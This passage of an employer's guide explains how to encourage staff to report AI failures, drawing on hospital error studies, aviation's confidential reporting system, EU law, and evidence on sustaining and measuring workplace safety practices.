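In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson wanted to know whether better-run hospital units made fewer mistakes with drugs. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, says trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, counting those that harmed a patient and those that could have. Separately,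 159 staff answered a survey about how well their unit worked.

The units whose staff thought most highly of their nurse manager had the most errors. The rank correlation between a unit's error rate and its manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Well-led nurses might really have made more mistakes, or they might have been more willing to talk about them. How each error came to light helps to decide between these explanations. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that the investigators knew about only because staff had volunteered them, but 0.31, which could easily be chance, for errors that also turned up in the charts. Nurses can keep quiet about an error but have much less control over what appears in a chart. If the well-led units had really made more mistakes, the correlation should have been about as strong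 for the charted errors as for the volunteered ones.

Another researcher, who hadn't seen the survey or the error counts, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

With only eight units, a couple of unusual ones could have shifted the results a lot. Answers to the survey's direct questions about willingness to report showed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. Edmondson accepted that her data couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The study is decent evidence that fear suppresses reports, but it can't show whether the open units were safer for patients.

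Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, gave the idea its usual name, psychological safety. It is a team's shared belief that it can take interpersonal risks, meaning that nobody will embarrass, reject or punish a member for speaking up. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer, asking, for example, whether the team held mistakes against people. The safer a team felt, the more its members said they asked for help, sought feedback and discussed errors (a correlation of 0.80). The correlation was 0.60 when managers outside the team rated these habits. That figure is probably more trustworthy, because people who are happy with their team tend to rate everything about it highly. Neither correlation shows that feeling safe causes these habits, since a team may feel safe because it already handles mistakes well.

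Edmondson also expected people to speak up more if they believed their team could make good use of what they said. But confidence in the team did not further predict speaking up once she controlled for psychological safety. She asked about general confidence, such as whether the team could achieve anything it set out to do, so her results don't show whether people stop reporting when nobody acts on their reports. They probably do, since many employees in the shadow security study felt that raising concerns had been pointless.

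In the 1996 study, units where staff spoke openly about errors and units where they were afraid to were sometimes in the same hospital, under the same rules. A promise from head office not to punish honest mistakes may therefore do little in a team whose manager blames people for them. Orders are a poor way to change this, but a manager can start by describing a recent AI mistake of their own at a team meeting, and colleagues can help fix the problem when someone else admits a mistake. The employer should worry more about a team that handles hundreds of AI-assisted documents and never reports a failure than about one that reports several a month.

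### When more reports mean fewer failures

Suppose a company has 100 AI failures in the six months before it starts a reporting programme, and staff report 5% of them. In the next six months there are 80 failures, and staff report 25% of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 80 |
| Share reported | 5% | 25% |
| Reports the employer receives | 5 | 20 |
| Failures nobody reports | 95 | 60 |

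If AI failures fall by a fifth but reports of them quadruple, a director who sees only the reports will think that AI has become four times as dangerous, and may respond with a crackdown that discourages reporting. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If failures rise from 100 to 120 while the share reported falls from 25% to 5%, reports drop from 25 to six, and the company will think it has improved.

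To interpret the number of reports, the employer needs a rough idea of the share of failures that staff report. It can estimate that share from failures it finds in some other way. Say it checks samples of finished work and finds 40 failures in each six-month period, of which staff had already reported two (5%) in the earlier period and ten (25%) in the later one. If staff made 5 reports in total in the earlier period and 20 in the later one, dividing by those shares gives an estimated 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 failures before and 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80 after.

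The estimate can change a lot when the overlap is small. If staff had reported one of the earlier 40 instead of two, the estimate for that period would have been 200. The method also assumes that the checks and the reports are equally likely to pick up any given failure. In practice, glaring errors are more likely to appear in both, so the method underestimates the total.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

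American aviation has had a system for reporting safety problems since 1975. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, sets out the rules. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report a safety problem, including their own mistake. The reports go to NASA instead of the FAA, because the FAA decided that people would report more freely to a third party.

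Suppose a pilot accidentally strays into restricted airspace and reports it to NASA. The report form has a strip with the pilot's name on it, which NASA may use to contact the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. It also removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone.

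That doesn't stop the FAA from learning about the flight in some other way, such as from radar. If it opens a case, the pilot can produce the stamped strip as proof of having reported the mistake. The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
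- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA does not keep reports of accidents and crimes confidential, and forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. Its analysts include retired controllers and mechanics and both active and retired pilots, but they can't have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. NASA also publishes regular summaries of what it learns.

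The FAA says that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System while NASA has run it. That is the regulator's own account, and its guidance has no figures on whether the system has made flying safer. But a pilot who reports an error has a record to point to if someone else brings it up later, which helps with a fear that AI users share.

The protection is also limited. A finding of violation stays on the record even when the FAA waives the penalty, so it presumably uses up the pilot's protection for the next five years. The system also covers only inadvertent violations, whereas many AI leaks happen when someone deliberately pastes in a file. An employer that copied that condition word for word could end up protecting almost nobody.

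### What it costs to admit using AI

Someone who reports an AI failure may have to reveal that AI did part of the work, and several experiments suggest that this alone lowers other people's opinion of them. A nurse who reports a drug error has no similar disclosure to make, because giving drugs is a known part of her job.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned of AI use in grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Even people who often used AI themselves reacted this way. It made no difference whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary, so an employer can't remove the stigma by ordering everyone to declare their AI use. The researchers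 say in a University of Arizona summary that trust seems to fall further when somebody else exposes the AI use. They don't know whether this loss of trust will shrink as AI becomes more common.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, reached a similar conclusion about colleagues and managers. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif began the research after employees at several organisations said they hesitated to use AI because of what others would think, not because of the quality of its output. In a poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) report that participants judged AI users lazier and less competent than people who had other help or none. In a hiring task with something at stake for the participants, those who didn't use AI themselves hired fewer AI users.

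Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had reviewers rate identical computer code. Reviewers who believed an engineer had used AI rated that engineer 9% less competent, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. An employer that relies on staff to admit AI failures openly may therefore hear least from the people whose reputations would suffer most. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people give less help to colleagues who work with AI, which is a problem because fixing a failure often takes two people.

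None of these experiments tested what happens to someone who reports a failure. That person is admitting to a mistake as well as to using AI, so the penalty is probably greater than the experiments suggest, though a manager might respect the honesty.

A simple calculation shows why people stay silent about AI mistakes, and what might change that. Suppose someone would lose 10 points of standing at work by admitting a mistake and 25 by getting caught hiding it. If they care only about their standing, they will keep quiet unless the chance of getting caught is above 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. For a file pasted into a personal chatbot on a phone, the chance may be more like 5%. The employer could then make reporting worthwhile through penalties alone by raising the loss for getting caught from 25 points to more than 200. It could also do so by reducing the loss for admitting the mistake to one point,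 since 1 ÷ 25 is 4%.

The numbers are invented, and many people report mistakes because they think it's right. But the calculation suggests that when failures are hard to detect, the reaction of managers and colleagues matters much more than the size of the penalty. Where detection is easy, as on a monitored company network, the threat of a penalty can have more effect.

### Threats of discipline

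In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, 78% of the executives said they wanted to discipline staff for unapproved AI use (Lichtenberg, 2026, *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*). WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, ran the survey. Only 21% of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy, and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved. The executives may not think the danger is great, since 62% said people overstate the risk of unapproved AI use compared with the risk of not using AI.

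People who want to discipline staff may not do it, although about half of the rule-breakers in PagerDuty's survey had faced some formal consequence. Both companies sell software to the employers they write about. Still, punishing staff under a rule that was never explained to most of them is unfair, and it teaches everyone else to keep quiet.

Punishing unapproved AI use discourages staff from reporting the worst failures. Suppose an employee realises that a patient's medical report is now in their personal ChatGPT account. The employer would want to know within the hour, while there may still be time to delete the conversation and warn the patient. If using the account is a disciplinary offence, the employee has a strong reason to delete the conversation and say nothing.

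An employer can avoid most of this by first explaining the rule and supplying a usable approved tool, then giving staff a month to declare, without consequences, what they have been using. After that it can discipline people who knowingly break the rule, but it should treat those who report themselves much more leniently than those it catches. Without that leniency, the employer would in most cases never learn of the breach. Some people will see this as letting rule-breakers off, which is a fair objection where the harm is serious.

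### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to report AI failures, but most of them don't have to yet. Once the relevant part applies, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system and identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider, and then the authorities. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A minor error, such as a chatbot putting the wrong date in an email, would rarely meet either definition.

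Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the EU AI Act's deadline for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mostly bought time. If she is right, the duties will take effect late but largely unchanged, and employers with high-risk systems might as well set up their reporting now.

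The Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are about telling people when they are dealing with AI or looking at certain AI-made content, not about failures.

Mills also warns that an organisation can take on the much heavier duties of a provider by repurposing someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. A recruiter could cause this without realising it by asking the company's general assistant to rank job applicants. The organisation may not find out unless someone mentions it, so it should ask staff to report any new use of AI to make decisions about people, even when nothing has gone wrong.

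For most offices the more pressing law is the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which already applies. An organisation that learns of a leak of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk leaks, so an employer should check which version is in force. Either deadline is much shorter than the nine days Anthropic took to tell Philadelphia's police about the false tip, although that wasn't a data leak. An employer can't meet either deadline if its staff take a week to decide whether to report a leak.

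### Setting up a reporting system

An anonymous form will attract people who don't trust the employer at all. But the employer can't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, such as which account a file went into, and the reporter can't later prove having come forward. Under a confidential system, one person knows the name and doesn't pass it on. For near misses, an employer can combine the two with a form that gives each reporter a random code, which the reporter uses to read and answer questions and can later show as proof. Reports of leaks need a name from the start, because the employer has to trace the data quickly.

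Whoever receives the reports should have no say in discipline, pay or promotion. That rules out the line manager and the human resources department. It may also rule out the security team, if that team searches the logs for unapproved use. A large employer could assign two or three people in a risk or quality department, who would remove names before passing the reports on. A firm of 30 people can't hide anyone's identity for long, so it might pay an outside adviser to receive the reports.

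A button in the approved assistant that automatically attaches the conversation could make reporting a wrong answer almost effortless. It wouldn't cover personal chatbots, though. The conversation may also contain client data, so only the people who receive the reports should be able to open it.

The employer should put the protection in writing. Borrowing from the FAA's conditions, it could promise that nobody will face a warning, a worse appraisal or dismissal over a failure they report, provided that:

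- they report it within the deadline;
- they weren't trying to harm anyone or to profit from it;
- they haven't had the same kind of failure in the past year, after someone showed them how to avoid it.

This is more generous than the FAA's version, because it protects someone who knew the rule and broke it to save time. The third condition stops staff from abusing that protection by pasting in client files every day and filing a report each evening. An employer with very sensitive data might offer only a reduced penalty for knowing breaches. That may be a mistake, because it would then hear about fewer breaches involving the files it most needs to trace.

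Staff should hear about the limits of the promise before they report anything. The promise can't bind a court, a regulator or a professional body, and it can't cover a crime. The employer may also have to tell a client about a leak, and the client may be able to work out who caused it.

The deadlines and the degree of compulsion depend on how quickly harm could spread:

| What happened | Must staff report it? | By when? | Who learns the name? |
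|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted data went into an uncleared tool | Yes | The same day | The people receiving reports, and whoever traces the data |
| A wrong answer reached a client or affected a decision about someone | Yes | The same day | The people receiving reports, and whoever corrects it |
| An agent acted outside the organisation in a way its user didn't want | Yes | Immediately, after stopping the agent | The people receiving reports, and whoever runs the agent |
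| A near miss | No | Whenever convenient | Nobody, if the reporter uses a code |

Aviation similarly separates compulsory from voluntary reports. Filing a voluntary report with NASA doesn't excuse anyone from reports that other rules require. The protection for voluntary reports should cover compulsory ones too, or staff will find reasons to think a leak was only a near miss.

There is no good evidence on how quickly to reply to a report. A report of a leak needs a reply from a person the same day, because whoever sent it is probably frightened and may have information needed to limit the damage. For everything else, two working days would match how long champions wait for answers. The reply should say what will happen next, even if that is nothing, and explain why.

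Staff who haven't reported anything also need to see that reports lead to changes. Once a month the employer could publish a short list of failures, without names, and what it changed in response to each. An entry might read, "The assistant gave an old tax rate in three client letters. We corrected the letters and added the current rates to its reference files." As with the problems that champions pass on, the employer should hold back a recognisable case until it has similar ones from other teams, or ask the reporter before publishing it.

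## Keeping the practice going after the launch

New reporting systems, tools, rules and champions get most of their attention in the first few weeks. Staff hear about them from the director, watch a demonstration and know that someone is checking, and that is enough for many to try the practice once. Whether they still follow it a year later depends more on how much time it takes, whether it seems useful, and whether anyone explains it to new staff. At Microsoft, engineers in departments where many people used the coding agent were far more likely to try it, but the link with continued use was weaker. At the Singapore hospital, hand hygiene fell back once the fear of SARS had gone.

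Staff turnover can weaken a practice even if nobody changes their mind about it. Suppose 80 of 100 staff check AI output properly, 20 people leave each year, and nobody teaches their replacements. If the leavers are typical, 64 of the 80 will remain after one year, 51 after two and 41 after three. Newcomers would pick up some of the habit from colleagues, but they would pick up shortcuts too. Funding can also run out, and managers can move on to another priority. AI tools may change until last year's habits no longer fit them.

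### Catheter infections in Michigan

A central line is a thin tube that hospital staff put into a large vein, ending near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can get into the blood through it. Pronovost's team at Johns Hopkins University and Michigan's hospital association set out to prevent these infections in a programme launched in October 2003. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, report results from 103 intensive care units, which had 85% of the state's intensive care beds. The work went in steps:

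1. A senior executive at each hospital signed a letter of commitment, and each unit formed a team that included a doctor and a nurse with a fifth of their time free for it.
2. The team leaders learned the method through conference calls every two weeks, coaching and statewide meetings twice a year, then taught their colleagues.
3. Units first started a general safety programme and a daily sheet of goals for each patient.
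4. Over the next six months they took on catheter infections and a type of pneumonia, in either order. For catheters, staff had to wash their hands, cover themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.
5. Infection-control staff counted the infections every month, and the teams got the results.

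The organisers also made the safe procedures easier to follow. Units put everything needed for a central line on one cart, and the organisers wrote to chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Six weeks later, 64% of the hospitals had chlorhexidine on those carts, whereas only 19% had included it in their central-line kits at the launch. Colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a procedure on the checklist, except in an emergency.

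Before the programme, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days patients spent with a catheter in place). Within three months the median was zero, and it stayed there for the rest of the 18-month study. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4, but a few units with very high rates probably raised the starting mean. The estimated fall was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

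#### After the grant ended

When the initial funding ended, the organisers told the teams to keep meeting, teach the procedures to new staff, keep counting infections and report the results to hospital leaders. Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010), in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, followed 90 of the 103 units for another 18 months. Three years after the units adopted the procedures, their median infection rate was still zero and the mean was 1.1.

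The other 13 units left because they didn't want to pay the hospital association's fee for further safety projects. Their infection rates had been similar to those of the units that stayed. Comparing the two groups afterward would have been the best available test of whether the upkeep worked, but the 13 units stopped sending data.

Nearly all the remaining units said they did the upkeep, but nobody formally checked. They also kept meeting about new safety projects, and the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan paid hospitals, at first for submitting their infection data and later for low infection rates. The gains lasted while the infection tracking, meetings and payments continued, so it's unclear which mattered most. The teams credited infection data they trusted, leaders who reviewed the data and provided resources, and a goal that the whole state shared rather than competed over.

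The Michigan programme had no comparison group, because every team wanted to take part and choose when to start. *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line-associated bloodstream infections* (2012) gave better evidence. In that trial, 45 units at 35 hospitals started the programme in March or October 2007, with the date set by lottery. Hospitals using the programme also improved faster than the general trend, according to *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013). So the Michigan programme probably did prevent infections, though perhaps fewer than the fall of two-thirds suggests.

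### The English attempt to repeat it

The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran a programme called Matching Michigan in more than 200 English intensive care units from April 2009 to March 2011. The units joined in four groups, one after another, so the evaluators could compare those in the programme with those still waiting to join.

In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Michigan's final rate. But each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after joining. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell just as fast. So the organisers couldn't show that the programme had added anything to an improvement that was happening anyway.

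Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 of the country's units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff there. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed its care, and staff in five said it had boosted what they were already doing. In the other 11, staff saw little effect beyond the new data collection.

#### A trend already under way

By 2009 most English units were already doing much of what the programme recommended. Its procedures had been government policy since 2007, and its main addition was that staff should wear hats and masks. Someone in one unit crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". In any given month, almost two-thirds of units reported no infections, so they had little room to improve.

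*Preventing bloodstream infections* (2011) reports that the number of intensive care patients with a central-line infection also fell in the United States, by 63% between 2001 and 2009. That figure can't show what would have happened without the Michigan programme, because it includes Michigan and the programme later spread to 45 states.

#### Pressure from outside

Government pressure may have caused much of the downward trend in England. From 2001, hospitals had to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. A 2006 law gave inspectors new powers, and from 2009 part of some hospitals' income depended on showing that they complied. If this pressure drove the improvement, mandates achieved much of what a programme that relied on colleagues was meant to achieve, and they reached nearly everyone.

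Pressure can also improve reported figures without improving care. English units chose their own way of counting infections, whereas Michigan's organisers wanted infection-control staff from outside the unit to do it. But the researchers saw consistently good handwashing on their visits, even in the two units outside the programme, so some of the improvement was real.

The same pressure made it harder to win staff support for the new programme. Many staff saw it as another order from above, and some suspected that the agency would use their data to shame them. In one hospital, executives sent emails asking why the unit hadn't submitted its figures, and a senior nurse said staff had gone back to "just tick boxing".

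#### Copying the checklist without the community

Another explanation is that the English programme left out what made the Michigan programme work. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) warn against "cargo cult" improvement, a term they adapt from the physicist Richard Feynman. He described islanders who built imitation runways after the war and waited for the cargo planes to come back. A hospital that copies Michigan's checklist without the social side of the programme may be doing much the same.

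In their account, 40 Michigan units signed up at first and others asked to join as word spread, partly because staying out began to look bad. Up to 500 people attended the residential workshops, where teams described their failures and how they dealt with colleagues who refused to cooperate. The organisers told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates varied between units, which made it hard to keep treating infections as unavoidable.

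English teams got two training sessions of a day or less and didn't meet again. The organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined them. With so little contact, most staff assumed that whatever their own unit did was normal. Only three of the 17 units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them, and staff in only eight understood that the checklist was for use while inserting a catheter.

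The transformed unit shows that the method could still work. Its first figures were much worse than staff expected. A young consultant arranged for senior nurses to watch insertions, including those by consultants, and encouraged the nurses to interrupt. The unit's infection rate fell to zero.

The social explanation is plausible but has the weakest support. Social scientists developed it afterwards with two of the Michigan programme's leaders, and nobody had studied the programme from the inside while it ran. Dixon-Woods and colleagues concede that Michigan may not have worked that way. They also note that the waiting English units weren't a clean comparison because they had already been exposed to the programme's ideas, so the evaluation may have understated its effect. The explanations are compatible. Earlier pressure had probably brought infection rates in most English units close to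 the lowest achievable level, and the English programme lacked the contact between units that might have helped the rest improve.

An employer could make the same mistake with AI. If a block and a clear policy already keep most client data out of public chatbots, another company-wide campaign will add little and may annoy people who think they've solved the problem. It makes more sense to focus on teams whose results surprise them. But the results have to be believable. Some English units dismissed high infection rates as bad data, while others took low rates as proof that nothing needed to change, even though their counts weren't always accurate.

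### When the money stops

From 1975 to 1998 the World Bank promoted a system of farming extension called Training and Visit in more than 50 developing countries. Extension agents attended regular training sessions and visited farmers on a fixed timetable. Anderson, Feder and Ganguly, in *The rise and fall of training and visit extension*, write that governments abandoned it mainly because its running costs were too high for their own budgets. The paper also mentions weak accountability, a lack of political support and the difficulty of showing which benefits came from the agents' work.

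An AI programme has a similar weakness, because champions' hours cost money every year but a launch budget may cover only the first. A finance director looking for savings will see that cost more easily than the leaks the programme prevented. An employer should decide before the launch which department will pay in the third year. If none will, it is better to run a smaller programme that can last.

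### When the champion leaves

Surgical patients often carry bacteria in their noses that can infect the wound. Three US veterans' hospitals wanted to switch from an ointment that patients had to apply twice a day for five days to a single iodine treatment just before the operation. Hockett Sherlock, Goedken and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies for the implementation of a nasal decolonization intervention*, interviewed 13 staff about the switch. At two hospitals, nurse champions led the change from the first discussions until it was routine. At the third, the champion left during planning. The evidence had persuaded the surgeons, but opponents objected to the extra work and the project stopped.

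The two successful champions worked hard to make themselves less necessary. At one hospital, the champion reported results to staff about every three months for the first year. An operating-room nurse checked whether colleagues used the iodine treatment and reminded them, because the champion worked elsewhere and thought staff would take reminders better from one of their own. After a year's trial, the champion wrote a standard procedure that let staff use the iodine without a prescription. The champions at the other hospital began with two surgical services that didn't mind change, and later wrote a policy and a yearly skills check for ward nurses.

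The operating-room nurse both recorded lapses and corrected them, which Goedken's earlier study of hand-hygiene champions advised against. This apparently worked, though the evidence is the champion's own account. Three hospitals are also too few to show that champions made the difference. The third hospital lost its champion before the treatment was in use, so it is an example of how a launch can fail and offers little evidence of how an established practice survives a departure.

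### Upkeep for AI

These programmes suggest several routines for safe AI use, but nobody seems to have tested them in an office.

#### Feedback and handovers

Besides the monthly list of failures, each team could get a quarterly page showing how many errors a second reader found in a sample of its finished work. Someone outside the team should choose the sample, and the team should be able to see the errors, so that it can't easily dismiss the result. The employer shouldn't rank the teams, since that would give them a reason to hide failures from each other.

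Error rates from small samples vary a lot by chance. If 10% of a team's documents contain an error, a sample of 20 will include none of those documents about one time in eight, and four or more about as often. A manager who reacts to each quarter's figure will mostly be reacting to chance. A running total for the past year, covering 80 documents, is a much better guide.

Champions need successors before they leave. Where two champions share a team, their six-month terms could start three months apart, so one always knows the job. The outgoing champion can hand over the list of permitted documents, the names of the people who answer questions, and any problems still open. Pronovost and colleagues suspect that the people who are good at starting a practice may not be good at sustaining it, though they have no data on this. If they're right, an enthusiast could run the launch and a more methodical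 colleague could take over.

New staff should learn the practice in their first week, before they copy whoever sits next to them. Fifteen minutes with the team's champion and the short document test would be enough for most jobs.

#### When the tool changes

A hospital can teach the same five procedures for years, but an AI provider may replace the model behind an assistant several times in that period. Staff need retraining when a change affects what they should do, and the retraining should cover only that change.

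| What changes | What could go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model runs the same assistant | Staff look for the old model's mistakes and miss new kinds | Champions rerun ten past tasks with known answers and show colleagues any new mistakes |
| The assistant can search more files, such as a shared drive | Restricted data appears in answers to people who shouldn't see it | The security team checks who can open which files before switching the feature on |
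| An agent that could only draft emails can now send them | A mistake reaches a client before anyone reads it | Keep sending switched off until each user has practised with test messages |
| The provider changes how it stores or uses data | A permitted document is no longer safe to enter | The security team updates the list and tells the teams that use that document |

This only works if someone hears about the change in time, so one named person in IT should read the provider's announcements and be able to delay new features. Staff would soon learn to ignore the messages if everyone were retrained after every update.

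A practice can also weaken as the AI improves. Suppose someone checks five AI-written documents a week and one in ten has a serious error. They will catch one about every two weeks, which regularly reminds them that checking is worthwhile. If a better model makes a serious error in one in 100 documents, they will catch one about every 20 weeks, and will probably start to skim long before then.

#### Review dates, and when to let a rule go

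In that example, skimming might be sensible. If each check takes ten minutes, catching one serious error used to take 100 minutes of work and now takes nearly 17 hours. That is worth the time for a court report about a child, but not for the minutes of a team meeting. The employer should decide openly which documents staff can skim, using the error rate in its own samples, because staff who decide for themselves may skim the court report too.

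Every rule about AI should therefore have a named owner and a review date, perhaps six months away for rules about particular tools and a year for the rest. The block on AI tools for Victoria's child protection staff had an end date from the start. At each review, the owner should ask the affected teams how they work around the rule, and then have to justify keeping it. If nobody justifies it, the rule should lapse unless the law requires it. Old rules do harm even when nobody enforces them, because staff who see several pointless ones will assume the next is pointless too.

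An employer can safely loosen a requirement when something else now serves the same purpose. For example, staff may no longer need to register an outside tool once the employer has approved it. A rule that seems to have worked is harder to judge, because a year without leaks could mean either that the danger has gone or that the rule is preventing them. If a serious leak would happen about once in five years without the rule, roughly four years in five would pass without one anyway. The employer could lift the rule in a few randomly chosen teams and keep sampling their work, but only where a failure would be easy to fix. The block on patient records and similar data should stay even after a year without leaks.

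The employer also has to make sure that retired rules are no longer enforced. At the Chinese medical-device company, some branches kept enforcing the old query quota for months after headquarters halved it. The announcement should give the date the old requirement ends and tell managers to stop checking it.

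## Judging whether the programme worked

Employers need some idea of what the programme has achieved to review a rule or decide whether to keep paying champions. Most will start from a dashboard, because figures such as active accounts and completed courses are easy to collect. These figures can all rise without staff working any more safely.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output by the number of code changes each engineer got accepted into the product, and the engineers met the target in the tenth month. But colleagues are supposed to check each change first, and the number of changes per reviewer had also doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share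 on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The company's measure counted accepted changes, so it did not capture this decline in review.

It's less clear that the product got worse. The share of changes reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that engineers had to undo didn't rise. A reviewer who leaves no comments may also have read the change carefully. Still, a company that wanted its staff to check AI output would have needed to measure something other than how much they produced.

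Counting AI use is a worse measure if people know that a high count looks good. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) describes a fad for running up as much AI use as possible, including an internal competition at Meta. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon scrapped its usage leaderboard. Employers turned against the fad mainly because of the cost, not safety.

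At the Chinese medical-device company, the number of queries alone would have made the lower quota look like a failure, although most of the queries it eliminated were filler. A more useful measure was the share of users who exceeded their quota by more than 10%, presumably because they had real questions. Gong and colleagues found that this share was 5% under the quota of 200 and 25% under the quota of 100.

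### Measures for the four practices

| Practice | The easy measure | How it can mislead | What to set beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the approved tool | Active accounts, or queries per person | Staff send filler to the approved tool and do real work in a personal account | An anonymous survey about the past month, with the same wording each time |
| Keeping restricted data out | Uploads that the filter blocks | The number falls if staff switch to their phones, and rises if IT makes the filter stricter | A sample of stored prompts, and the short document test |
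| Checking output and limiting agents | Sign-offs, or agents' permission settings | People sign without reading, and a person who must approve every action may approve them all | A second reader's error count in finished work, and documents with planted errors |
| Reporting failures | Number of reports | More reports can mean more failures or more honesty | The share of independently discovered failures that staff had already reported |

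The second measure in each row has faults too. People misremember how they use AI as well as hiding it. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), only 12 of 52 people who shared their chat histories had correctly named what they used AI for most often. People also use AI for things they don't expect to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would ask AI for another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. If the errors stay the same from one survey to the next, the measured change may still be accurate. But the programme itself may change the answers, because staff who have sat through a talk on approved tools know what they ought to say.

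Software that searches work computers for unapproved agents doesn't rely on staff remembering what they used, but it can miss a lot. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built such a detector and found that most of its scans missed an agent that ran only occasionally. A falling count could therefore mean that there are fewer agents or that the scans happened to miss more of them.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether people check well. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a new way of showing people what an AI agent had done. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. An employer that judged a similar improvement by surveying staff about their confidence would have recorded a success despite little or no gain in accuracy.

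#### Planting errors

The most direct test of checking is to plant known errors in some documents and see who catches them. The test also has to count false alarms. Suppose two teams each get 20 documents, ten with a planted error. One team flags eight of the faulty documents and one of the sound ones. The other flags all ten faulty documents and nine of the sound ones. The second team caught more errors only because it flagged nearly everything, which it would soon stop doing in real work.

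Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose testing of this kind, and their numerical example shows how much false alarms matter. If reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the share of errors they catch rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no improvement in skill. Gan and Gan also argue that good automatic checks can leave people worse at checking without them. They cite a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Before AI-assisted detection was introduced, doctors found a growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures done without AI. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. An employer whose staff rely on an AI checker should occasionally test them without it.

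Staff should know that some documents contain planted errors, but not which ones. If this makes them read everything more carefully, that is a benefit. Someone outside the team has to keep a list of the test documents and remove every planted error before a document is passed on. The result will probably overstate how well staff catch errors in real work, where errors are much rarer and people are more likely to skim.

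Nobody seems to have an equivalent test for reporting. An employer could try one by having the assistant give an obviously wrong answer to a harmless question, such as the date of the office party, and counting how many people press the report button. This would measure whether people report the assistant's errors, but not whether they would admit their own mistakes.

#### What an outsider can ask

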